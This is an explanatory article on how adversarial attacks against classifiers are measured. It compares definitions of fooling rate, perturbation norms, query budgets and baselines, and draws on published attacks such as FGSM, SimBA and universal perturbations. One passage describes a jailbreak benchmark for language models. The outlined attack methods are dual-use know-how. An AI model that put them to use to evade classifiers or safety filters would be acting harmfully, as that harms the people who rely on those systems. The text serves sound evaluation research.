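# Measuring adversarial attacks on classifiers: fooling rates and the number of perturbations needed

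## What a measurement of an attack has to record

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image, speech and text classifiers, spam filters, malware detectors, and systems that recognise people by their face or the way they walk. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them evasion attacks in its taxonomy. It dates early instances to 1988 and 2004, before two groups independently found an effective way to produce them against neural networks in 2013.

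Researchers usually score an attack by its fooling rate, the share of inputs on which it succeeds, and by how much change or how many attempts it needed. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker wanted, knew and could alter. Depending on these conditions, a fooling rate of 90% can indicate a serious weakness or a trivial one.

### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For a neural network that classifies greyscale images, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, often on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network computes a score for every label, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Researchers treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's label is the one with the highest probability (Carlini and Wagner, 2016,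 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). That probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a network gives an image 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", so it labels the image "cat" with 60% confidence. An attack that lowers "cat" to 0.46 and raises "dog" to 0.44 reduces the confidence without changing the label, though a slightly larger shift would change it to "dog".

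The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered input and the original. If the classifier gets the altered input wrong, that input is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by attacking GoogLeNet, an image classifier with a thousand labels. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. The two photographs look the same to a human eye.

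Goodfellow and his co-authors made the change in one step. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up over many values. In a simple linear model with *n* input values and weights of average magnitude *m*, moving every value by *ε* in the worst direction shifts the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With *ε* = 0.007 and *m* = 0.1, the shift is 0.07 for 100 values and 105 for 150,000 values, roughly the number in a small colour photograph.

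### What the attacker wants and knows

The panda attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would have counted as a success, and the classifier happened to output "gibbon". A targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder by an amount that depends on the label. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran their targeted attacks in three ways, with a random target, with the easiest wrong label to produce, and with the hardest. A report of a targeted result needs to include how the target was chosen, because otherwise readers can't tell which of these cases was measured.

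Sometimes only one direction of error matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care a great deal about malicious programs classified as harmless and very little about the reverse.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its internal parameters, and can compute directly which changes will push it toward a wrong answer, as in the panda example. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which receive the classifier's confidences, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the label. A score-based attacker can tell that the confidence in "cat" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.46, while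 a decision-based attacker sees no sign of progress until the label changes. Gray-box attacks lie in between, and the attacker may know the network's design but not its parameters. An attacker without full access can also train a substitute classifier, attack that with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the real one.

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker computes a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to build one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation did not fool the classifier on an image, the researchers computed the smallest additional change that would alter the image's label, added it to the perturbation, and scaled the total back if it exceeded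 a size limit. They repeatedly went through the set until the perturbation fooled the classifier on enough of the images.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports perturbations built from 10,000 images, with a limit of 10 on the change to any pixel value (the largest value in an image averaged about 250). They changed the labels of 93.3% of 50,000 other images for a network called CaffeNet and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. Finding a universal perturbation takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it once and then only has to add the result to each new image, whereas a per-input attack requires a new search for every image. Fooling rates for the two kinds of attack therefore do not belong in the same column of a table, even when the classifier and the images are identical.

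### The size of a change

Three measures of size dominate the literature. Each takes the perturbation as a list of numbers and returns a single number.

- **L0** is the number of entries that are not zero. For an image it is the number of altered pixels, however much each one changed.
- **L2** is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every entry, add the squares, take the square root.
- **L∞** ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single entry, ignoring its sign.

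If an attack turns the four-pixel grey image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two entries differ from zero, so L0 = 2. Their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so L2 = √0.25 = 0.5. The largest change is 0.4, so L∞ = 0.4.

Suppose a second attack changes each of the four pixels by 0.1, with the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Its L0 is 4, its L2 is 0.2 and its L∞ is 0.1. The second change is twice as large as the first by L0, but less than half as large by L2 and L∞. We can therefore say which attack needs the smaller change only after specifying the measure.

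The scale of the pixel values also matters because it changes the L2 and L∞ norms. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, the first perturbation has an L2 of 127.5 and an L∞ of 102, while its L0 is still 2. Carlini and Wagner report everything on the scale from 0 to 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a limit of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1.

None of the three measures reliably indicates what a person would notice. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show a photograph in which their attack altered 0.04% of the pixels, and the altered pixels stand out. In another version of the same photograph, the attack altered 2.7% of the pixels, but the changes are hard to see. This is because the second attack limited how much it could alter each pixel, allowing larger changes in busy regions of the picture and none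 in flat ones.

### How often, how large, how much effort

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) separates three quantities that papers tend to conflate: how often the attack succeeds, how large the perturbation is, and how many queries the attack needed. A query is one input submitted to the classifier for an answer. "Number of perturbations" can refer to either the size of the perturbation or the number of queries, since some writers count altered pixels and others count attempts.

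The paper's own attack, SimBA, is simple enough to show how the three quantities can vary separately. It picks a random direction, which in the basic version is one colour value of one pixel, and adds a fixed step. If the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, SimBA keeps the change; if not, it tries subtracting the step instead. Then it picks another direction. A variant, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth patterns that spread over the whole image.

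In untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, the basic version used a median of 944 queries and the variant used 582. In targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. But the variant had still not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the basic version succeeded on all of them. Which attack is better therefore depends on whether query count or success rate matters more.

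An attack may also need less effort if it is allowed a larger perturbation. After *T* steps of length *ε*, SimBA's perturbation has an L2 norm of at most *ε*√*T*, so it can reach 20 after 10,000 steps of 0.2 or 2,500 steps of 0.4. An experimenter can therefore make SimBA look faster by letting it make larger changes, and a table that lists only queries will not show this.

The effort an attack takes can be measured in different units. An attacker who pays for access is charged by the query. Guo and colleagues put the price of Google's image service at $1.50 per thousand queries, and the cost of some rival attacks at up to $150 per image. For a researcher running the network on a local machine, the natural unit is computation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also calls this unit a "query", but counts every forward pass (computing an answer) and every backward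 pass (computing which changes would make the answer worse), so query counts from different papers may not be comparable.

Some recent work reports these quantities separately. The benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) has separate columns for the success rate, forward and backward passes, running time, and how close the attack comes to the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the comparison. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports the success rate within a stated maximum number of queries, along with the mean and median number of queries used by the attacks that succeeded.

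Others still rely on the rate alone. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) objects to this in medical imaging. Across 3,500 combinations of data, classifier, attack and size limit, it found almost no correlation between success rate and the size of the perturbation. The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less well than it appears to. The study used networks trained on everyday photographs, without retraining them on the medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. Such networks will get many of these images wrong even without an attack. The success rate therefore starts high and has little room to rise with the size of the perturbation, so one would expect a correlation of roughly zero.

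### Why a fooling rate needs a budget

A budget is the most that an attacker may change or spend on one input, in a stated unit. It can limit size, effort or both; Guo and colleagues write the black-box attacker's problem with a ceiling on L2 and a second ceiling on queries. Without a budget the fooling rate says very little, as two invented attacks on the same hundred photographs show:

- Attack P alters at most five pixels in each photograph and fools the classifier on 60 of them.
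- Attack Q swaps each photograph for a picture of something else and fools the classifier on all 100.

Q has the higher fooling rate, but its result tells us nothing about the classifier, which may well have labelled every substitute picture correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that with no limit on the change, any attack should eventually reach 100%, "even if only by switching the input". Even without switching the input, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, whose original label a classifier can only guess. When an attack has no limit, they recommend reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. One can instead set a limit, state it, and count anything beyond it as a failure.

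A measurement has to state at least one budget, but one may not be enough, because the ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues took classifiers that other researchers had hardened against attack and ranked them by adversarial accuracy, the share of all inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack. When they varied the budget under L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 of the classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞ on ImageNet, a much larger set, all ten moved at least two places.

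### Ten constructed inputs

The numbers in the table below are made up. An imaginary classifier labels ten images, A to J. Attack X is untargeted and works on one image at a time, altering more and more pixels until the classifier mislabels the image or the attack reaches its cap of 100 altered pixels. Later calculations use these ten images.

| Input | Label before the attack | Result of attack X | Pixels altered at first success |
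|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | wrong label | 2 |
| B | correct | wrong label | 3 |
| C | correct | wrong label | 5 |
| D | correct | wrong label | 8 |
| E | correct | wrong label | 12 |
| F | correct | wrong label | 60 |
| G | correct | still correct at the cap | none by 100 |
| H | correct | still correct at the cap | none by 100 |
| I | wrong | a different wrong label | no entry |
| J | wrong | the same wrong label | no entry |

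I and J have no entry in the last column because the classifier had them wrong before the attack altered a single pixel.

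## Deciding when an input counts as fooled

The classifier misclassified some inputs, such as images I and J, before the attack. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs count as fooled and whether they belong in the total. At least five definitions of the fooling rate are in use. Four give 70%, 75%, 80% and 60% for attack X, and the fifth applies only to targeted attacks.

The definitions compare up to three labels: the classifier's label *f*(*x*) for the original input *x*, its label *f*(*x*′) for the altered input *x*′, and the true label *y* of the original.

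### Five definitions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count an image as fooled if the universal perturbation changes the label the classifier gives it, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), regardless of the true label. They divide the number of fooled images by the number of all images. Image I therefore counts as fooled, since it went from one wrong label to another, while J does not. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for untargeted attacks.

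*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The study simulates an attacker who places metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle so that a classifier of radar images mislabels it. An image counts as fooled if *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, and the total contains only images with *f*(*x*) = *y*, which excludes images I and J. *SAIPAS* cites the paper on universal perturbations for the term "fooling rate" but uses a different formula. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio track of models that take in sound, video and text, also counts only answers that were right before the attack, on the grounds that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the rate.

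A simpler option is to count every input that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, and divide by all inputs. The result is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy. Curl and colleagues did this with medical images, and another study did it with gait recognition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a similar measure for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt reworked to get a forbidden answer from a model, and the benchmark's attack success rate is the share of all answers under attack that break the rules.

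*Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (Sun and Sun, 2020) defines the fooling rate as clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. The accuracy of one classifier, which identifies a three-dimensional object from a single picture, fell from 92.75% to 25.49%, so the paper reports a fooling rate of 67.26%. This is a difference in percentage points, and computing it requires no record of what happened to any individual image.

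For targeted attacks, Weng and colleagues exclude images of the attacker's chosen class *t* and count how many of the rest are labeled *t*, *f*(*x*′) = *t*. Including images of class *t* would give a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes a "targeted fooling rate" of 10% even if the attack changed nothing.

### The ten images under each definition

Comparing the labels before and after the attack sorts the images into five groups.

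| Group | Before the attack | After the attack | Images | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | right | right | G, H | 2 |
| RW | right | wrong | A to F | 6 |
| WR | wrong | right | none | 0 |
| WD | wrong | a different wrong label | I | 1 |
| WS | wrong | the same wrong label | J | 1 |

The table below gives the results of the four untargeted definitions, where *N* is the total number of images, here ten. The last column shows the score of an "attack" that returns every image unchanged.

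| Definition | Formula | Attack X | No change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes, over all inputs | (RW + WR + WD) / *N* | 7/10 = 70% | 0% |
| Right becomes wrong, over inputs that were right | RW / (RR + RW) | 6/8 = 75% | 0% |
| Wrong after the attack, over all inputs | (RW + WD + WS) / *N* | 8/10 = 80% | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy | (RW − WR) / *N* | 80% − 20% = 60 points | 0 points |

The success rule and the denominator are separate choices. For example, someone who counts only images that go from right to wrong, but divides by all ten images, gets 6/10 = 60%.

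All the differences come from I and J. If the experimenter attacks only A to H, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, and every definition gives a fooling rate of 75%. Many researchers therefore select only correctly classified inputs before they start. They still need to report how many inputs they discarded.

### From the fooling rate to adversarial accuracy

Papers often give a clean accuracy and a fooling rate, and readers multiply them to estimate how accurate the classifier is under attack. Let *C* be the clean accuracy, (RR + RW) / *N*, and let *F* be the right-becomes-wrong rate, RW / (RR + RW). Since 1 − *F* = RR / (RR + RW),

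*C* × (1 − *F*) = RR / *N*.

Adversarial accuracy is (RR + WR) / *N*. Hence

adversarial accuracy = *C* × (1 − *F*) + WR / *N*.

The shortcut is exact when WR is zero, that is, when the attack never turns a wrong label into the right one. For attack X, it gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, which matches the two images out of ten that are still classified correctly. Replacing *F* with the other definitions gives 24% (label change), 16% (wrong after the attack) or 32% (fall in accuracy) instead of the correct 20%.

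WR is zero whenever the experimenter attacks only correctly classified inputs and leaves the misclassified ones unchanged. It can be above zero for a universal perturbation, which also alters the images that the classifier got wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most images toward a few "dominant" labels. If a misclassified image belongs to one of those classes, the perturbation may correct it. If attack X had moved J to its true label, the right-becomes-wrong rate would still be 75% and the product still 20%, but adversarial accuracy would be 30%.

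The problem is worst with two labels, where changing a wrong label always corrects it. If a classifier gets 60 of 100 inputs right and an attack flips every label, the label-change rate and the right-becomes-wrong rate are both 100%. But the classifier is now right on the other 40 inputs, so its accuracy has fallen by only 20 points.

The fall in accuracy equals *C* × *F* − WR / *N*. If the attack corrects no misclassified inputs (WR = 0), dividing the fall by the clean accuracy gives *F*. For the classifier that fell from 92.75% to 25.49%, *F* is 67.26 / 92.75, or about 72.5%. The fall cannot exceed the clean accuracy, so reporting it as the fooling rate would give 90% for a classifier that drops from 90% to zero and 50% for one that drops from 50% to zero, although the attack has defeated both completely.

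The choice of definition can matter more when the clean error is larger. The label-change rate is *C* × *F* plus the share of inputs that were wrong and changed label, so it lies between *C* × *F* and *C* × *F* plus the clean error. The main classifier in *SAIPAS* had a test accuracy of 99.6%. At that accuracy, a right-becomes-wrong rate of 69.1% puts the label-change rate between 68.8% and 69.2%, a negligible difference.

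The choice between true and predicted labels matters much more in *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020), which attacked a classifier that got only 72.3% of the images in TinyImageNet right. The paper defines the fooling ratio by whether the label changes, but it uses the same symbol for the original image's predicted label and, a little earlier, for its true label. It reports a ratio of 88.55% for the one-step attack of the panda example. If this was measured against true labels and the attack corrected no errors, then 84.2% of the correctly classified images became misclassified. If it was measured against predicted labels, that share could be anything from 84.2% to 100%. Ding and colleagues attribute the high ratios to the classifier's moderate accuracy. With true labels this is partly automatic, because 27.7% of the images count as fooled before the attack begins. With predicted labels,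 those images don't count as fooled unless the attack changes their labels, so the explanation would have to be that this classifier's labels are easier to change.

### Whether the true label survives

Most of these definitions use the original input's true label to assess the classifier's output on the altered input. This is fair only if the alteration doesn't change the true label. Attack Q broke this condition by replacing each photograph with a picture of something else.

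Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three ways to count an input as fooled. In a "prediction change", the new label differs from the old prediction. In a "corrupted instance", it differs from the original's true label, and in an "error region" example, it differs from the altered input's true label. If the classifier labels both the original photograph and Q's substitute correctly, the first two conditions hold and the last fails. They note that the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small. We can't assume this when the classifier is inaccurate or the size limit is generous.

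*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls an attack consistent if it leaves the true label intact. One of its error measures counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before a consistent attack and incorrectly after it. The paper works in a mathematical setting where a known function gives the true label of any input, including altered ones. For photographs, the experimenter has to rely on a small limit on the perturbation's size to preserve the label, or ask people what they see.

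The altered images in *AdvFoolGen* differ visibly from the originals, though they keep some colours and patterns. When Ding and colleagues tested defences, they judged it unfair to hold a defence to the original labels, so they gave the altered images additional ones. The same objection applies to their fooling ratios of 95% to 98% on TinyImageNet, because some of the images counted as successes may no longer show the original object.

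### Comparing with no attack and with random noise

A fooling rate should be reported with the clean error rate on the same inputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* runs both the unmodified and the attacked prompts, and reports the baseline rate of unsafe answers with the attack success rate. If a model breaks the rules in 15% of answers without an attack and 40% with one, the attack accounts for a net rise of 25 percentage points. Comparing the two answers to each prompt is more informative than subtracting the rates, because the same net rise could come from 25 new violations per 100 prompts, or from 30 new violations and 5 answers that became safe.

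Targeted fooling rates also need a baseline measured on clean images. Excluding images of the target class still leaves any images of other classes that the classifier already mistakes for the target. If the target is "fox" and the classifier labels 3% of the clean images of other animals as foxes, an attack that changes nothing has a targeted fooling rate of 3%.

Clean error is the classifier's error rate on unchanged inputs. A second baseline, the fooling rate of random perturbations of the same size, shows whether any change that large would have worked as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation for the network CaffeNet with random perturbations of equal L2 norm. The universal perturbation changed the labels of 85% of the validation images, while the random ones changed 10%, so most of the effect comes from the perturbation's direction. A fooling rate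 of 15% would have been a much weaker result than it looks, because random perturbations already reach 10%.

In an intermediate case, they computed 100 directions shared by the smallest label-changing perturbations of many images, then picked a random combination of those directions, again with the same L2 norm. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of a new set of images. The score of a "random" baseline thus depends heavily on what the experimenter randomises, so reports should specify this.

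Lemeire and colleagues adapted the idea to a physical attack. A classifier might fail simply because reflectors put bright spots into the radar image, so they placed four reflectors at random, keeping neighbours 90 degrees apart to ensure that one always faced the radar. The average fooling rate was 7.4%, compared with 69.1% for the optimised arrangement. This control is more convincing than random pixel noise would have been, because the attacker could build the random arrangement.

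The random noise used for comparison must match the attack in the measure that the attack limits. An attack that alters five pixels should be compared with noise that alters five randomly chosen pixels, and an attack with an L∞ limit with noise of the same L∞ size. If an attack submits hundreds of queries and keeps whatever works, the noise should get the same number of tries. When one random draw has a 1% chance of changing an image's label, the chance that at least one of 100 independent draws will change it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

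### Averaging over inputs or over classes

Lemeire and colleagues computed a fooling rate for each of ten vehicle classes and averaged the ten rates. Their dataset, MSTAR, has between 428 and 1,415 images per class, so the average is not the share of all images on which the attack succeeded.

To see how much the two averages can differ, suppose the classifier classified every clean image correctly, and an attack fooled it on 90% of the images in each of the three largest classes and 50% in each of the other seven. The average over classes is (3 × 90 + 7 × 50) / 10 = 62%. The average over images is 71%, because the three largest classes hold 3,980 of the 7,434 images.

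An average over classes makes sense when the class sizes are an accident of data collection, as they probably are here, because only some of the vehicles have images at all four radar angles. If the test set reflects how often each class occurs in use, an average over inputs better estimates how often the attack would work. In either case, the per-class rates are worth publishing, because an average of 50% can hide that the attack always succeeds on one class and never on another.

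Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the fooling rate can also give the wrong adversarial accuracy when both are class averages, even if the classes are equally large. If one class has a clean accuracy of 100% and a fooling rate of 0%, and another has a clean accuracy of 50% and a fooling rate of 100%, the averages are 75% and 50%, and the product is 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 37.5%. The actual adversarial accuracy is 50%, because under attack the classifier is still right on every input in the first class but wrong on every input in the second.

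### Testing a universal perturbation on new inputs

A universal perturbation may have a higher fooling rate on the inputs used to fit it than on other inputs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report fooling rates for six networks, both on the 10,000 images used to build the perturbations and on new images. The two rates differed by at most 2.4 points for any network under either limit. Under the L∞ limit, GoogLeNet's rate was 80.8% on the images used to build the perturbations and 78.9% on new images, while CaffeNet's was 93.1% and 93.3%.

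The fooling rate of a universal perturbation depends heavily on the number of images used to compute it. With only 500 images, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation set, which is impressive for a network with 1,000 labels but far below 78.9%. Reports of a universal perturbation's fooling rate should therefore include the number of images used.

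Lemeire and colleagues found the same pattern with reflectors. For one vehicle, the arrangement worked on 72.9% of the radar images used to optimise it and 71.0% of the others. As they spaced the training images further apart in viewing angle, both rates fell and the gap widened. At 90-degree spacing, the average fooling rate was 37.0%.

Researchers who build twenty perturbations, try them all on the test set and publish the best have chosen that perturbation partly for those inputs, which is an easy mistake to make. To avoid it, they need a third set of inputs, kept aside until the choice is final. Testing on the classifier's own training data is a further complication. Lemeire and colleagues kept some training images in their evaluation to cover every viewing angle.

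### Which wrong label the classifier gives

All these definitions except the targeted rate treat every wrong label as equally bad. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) object in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* that confusing two breeds of dog is often harmless, unlike misreading a stop sign. This matters particularly for ImageNet because about 12% of its categories are dogs.

One study ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 validation images that the networks had classified correctly, and proposed three measures to supplement the fooling rate. The simplest is FR@*K*, the share of images whose original label is no longer among the *K* labels with the highest confidence. FR@1 is the ordinary label-change rate. If an attack moves the original label "cat" from first place to second, it succeeds under FR@1 but fails under FR@2.

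Mopuri and colleagues computed FR@*K* for values of *K* from 1 to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means the attack pushed the original label further down the list.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as in the panda example (FGSM) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
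| Many small steps away from the true label (PGD) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Smallest change that crosses a boundary (DeepFool) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal perturbation built without data | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both had very high ordinary fooling rates, but almost always just swapped the top two labels. Across all 10,000 images, DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place.

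This difference in what the attacks do to a classifier is real, but it is a poor basis for calling one attack stronger. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the label changes and stops there, so the old label must still score almost as high as the new one. PGD keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed and may use its whole allowance (an L∞ of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale). Mopuri and colleagues' own tests support this reading. When they raised the step size of Carlini and Wagner's attack, it did better on all three of their measures but visibly distorted the images. That attack's 0.02 therefore reflects its step size as well as its method.

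In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding and colleagues report a "top-5" fooling ratio of 83.77% for DeepFool on TinyImageNet. If this ratio is FR@5, the corresponding figure from Mopuri and colleagues is zero. The images and networks differ, but a gap that large more likely comes from different attack settings or a different meaning of "top-5".

The other two measures count a label change only if the old and new labels are sufficiently unlike each other:

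- QI-Wup uses the Wu-Palmer score, which rates how close two words are in a hierarchy of meanings. A change counts if the score is below 0.7.
- QI-Vis uses the network's own last layer, which holds a list of weights for every label. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and a change counts if it is below 0.1.

QI-Wup and QI-Vis can disagree. DeepFool caused GoogLeNet to confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which looks similar but is otherwise largely unrelated. Their Wu-Palmer score is 0.46, so the change counts as severe under QI-Wup. For this pair and another like it, the network's own similarities were 0.17 and 0.23, so neither change counts under QI-Vis.

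On both measures, universal perturbations generally did more damage than attacks on individual images. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the dominant labels. After the universal attack on GoogLeNet, the labels of all 50,000 validation images came from 17% of the categories, and an image given one of a few fixed labels will usually end up with one far from its original label. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack did the least damage. The ranking of the networks also depended on the measure. ResNet-152 had the smallest areas in the table and the lowest QI-Wup of the four, but the highest QI-Vis.

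Both thresholds make it rather easy for an attack to succeed. About 95% of label pairs fall below each of them, so an attack that assigned wrong labels at random would score about 95%. A lower threshold would single out the more serious confusions, and anyone who uses these measures should choose it before seeing the results. The printed formula for targeted attacks also has its inequality the wrong way round. In the text, a near miss (a label similar to the target) counts as a success, but the formula gives a point when the new label is *unlike* the target.

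When a system has few labels and the consequences of each kind of error are known, a table of original labels against new ones is more direct than any similarity score. For example, the designer of a traffic-sign reader can look up how often "stop" became "speed limit".

### Conditions other than a wrong label

Papers may require more than a wrong label to count an attack as successful, and some don't require a wrong label at all. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks and recorded which of three conditions each paper imposed: that the classifier gives the wrong label, that the attack stays within a fixed number of queries, and that the change stays within a size limit. It defines the success rate over images that the classifier originally labeled correctly. Its counts are below.

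| Wrong label required | Query limit required | Size limit required | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 9 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 6 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |

Only two of the 20 papers imposed all three. The two papers in the last row, on the qFool and GeoDA attacks, report the median size of the change after a given number of queries. Mahmood and Rathbun complain that this doesn't show what share of the images the classifier got wrong.

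The survey's main example compares two attacks on the same network, Inception v3. The Square attack has a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM has a rate of 100% (98% in the survey's table of results). But Square had to keep its perturbations within an L2 norm of 5, while ZO-ADMM had no size limit, so we can't tell from these rates which attack is better.

A comparison needs matching conditions, but they aren't enough. P-RGF, an attack in the same row of the table as Square, reached 98.1% on Inception v3, but its L2 limit was about 16.4, more than three times Square's. The kind of limit matters too. Square reached 99.7% on the same network with an L∞ limit of 0.05 instead of the L2 limit. Mahmood and Rathbun therefore ask for the values of the limits as well as the yes-or-no answers. Four years later, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still found researchers judging attacks by incompatible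 criteria, with some reporting a success rate within a size limit and others a median size.

### A default definition and when to depart from it

For an untargeted attack on labelled inputs, the best default is to report the percentage of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong, along with the clean error. Whatever the clean accuracy, this rate is 0% for an attack that does nothing and 100% for one that defeats the classifier completely. The result for attack X would read: "With at most 100 altered pixels, the attack fooled the classifier on 6 of the 8 images it had labelled correctly (75%). The classifier had mislabelled 2 of the 10 images before the attack." Readers can calculate adversarial accuracy from these counts if the experimenter also reports how many inputs the attack corrected.

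The default is weak for comparing classifiers because each classifier's fooling rate has its own denominator. Suppose one classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack fools it on 45 of them, while another gets only the 60 easiest right and the attack fools it on 24. The fooling rates are 50% and 40%, which favours the second classifier. But under attack the first is still right on 45 images and the second on 36. Adversarial accuracy is the better measure for this comparison and for estimating how often a system will be right under attack.

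Label change is the right definition where no true labels exist, such as for unsorted pictures from a camera already in use. It also suits measuring whether a classifier's output is stable, regardless of whether it is correct. However, the clean error stays unknown, and some perturbations counted as successes may have changed a wrong label to the correct one.

If the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, such as being identified as a specific other person, only the targeted rate measures success. The fall in accuracy is mainly useful for reading older papers that report nothing else. Dividing it by the clean accuracy gives a lower bound on the right-becomes-wrong rate, because any input the attack corrects makes the fall smaller.

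## Choosing what to count as a perturbation

For attack X, the number of perturbations was the number of altered pixels. Other researchers count optimisation steps, queries or whole attempts against a system. These counts can differ by a factor of a thousand or more for the same attack.

### One attack, four counts

Suppose a black-box attack on a colour photograph is allowed to alter five pixels at a time. At each step it moves one of the five to a new position and tries two colours there, which takes two queries. It keeps the better colour if the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. After 1,500 steps the label changes.

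| Unit | Count | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered in the final picture | 5 | Altering the object or scene, and the risk that someone notices |
| Optimisation steps | 1,500 | Computing time |
| Queries | 3,000 | Fees, waiting time, and the risk of hitting a query limit |
| Attempts against the real system | 1 or 3,000 | The risk of a lockout or of getting caught |

The number of attempts depends on where the attacker searches for the perturbation. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can run all 3,000 queries on the copy and show the real system only the finished picture. An attacker without a copy has to send every query to the real system, so each query counts as an attempt. This difference matters a lot when each attempt is a physical act, such as walking past a camera.

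The pixel count measures how difficult an attack is only if each altered pixel takes work or attracts attention. Someone editing an image file can change 500 pixels as easily as five. Croce and Hein describe the count more as a test of how well the classifier works despite broken pixels or a large local change, such as dirt on a windscreen.

Steps are the least comparable unit, because each attack defines its own. Guo and colleagues report that SimBA, the random-direction attack described earlier, needs 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Each step of the attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) takes 400 queries. Against one network, that attack needed an average of 40 steps, or 16,000 queries, to find an adversarial image with one altered pixel.

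The same attack steps can give different totals depending on how forward and backward passes are counted. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count each pass as one query, so 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each total 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts a backward pass as two units because it takes more computation, so the same 1,000 steps total 3,000 units.

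The main count should be in the unit that limits the attacker in question, with the others reported alongside it.

### Pixels, colour channels and percentages

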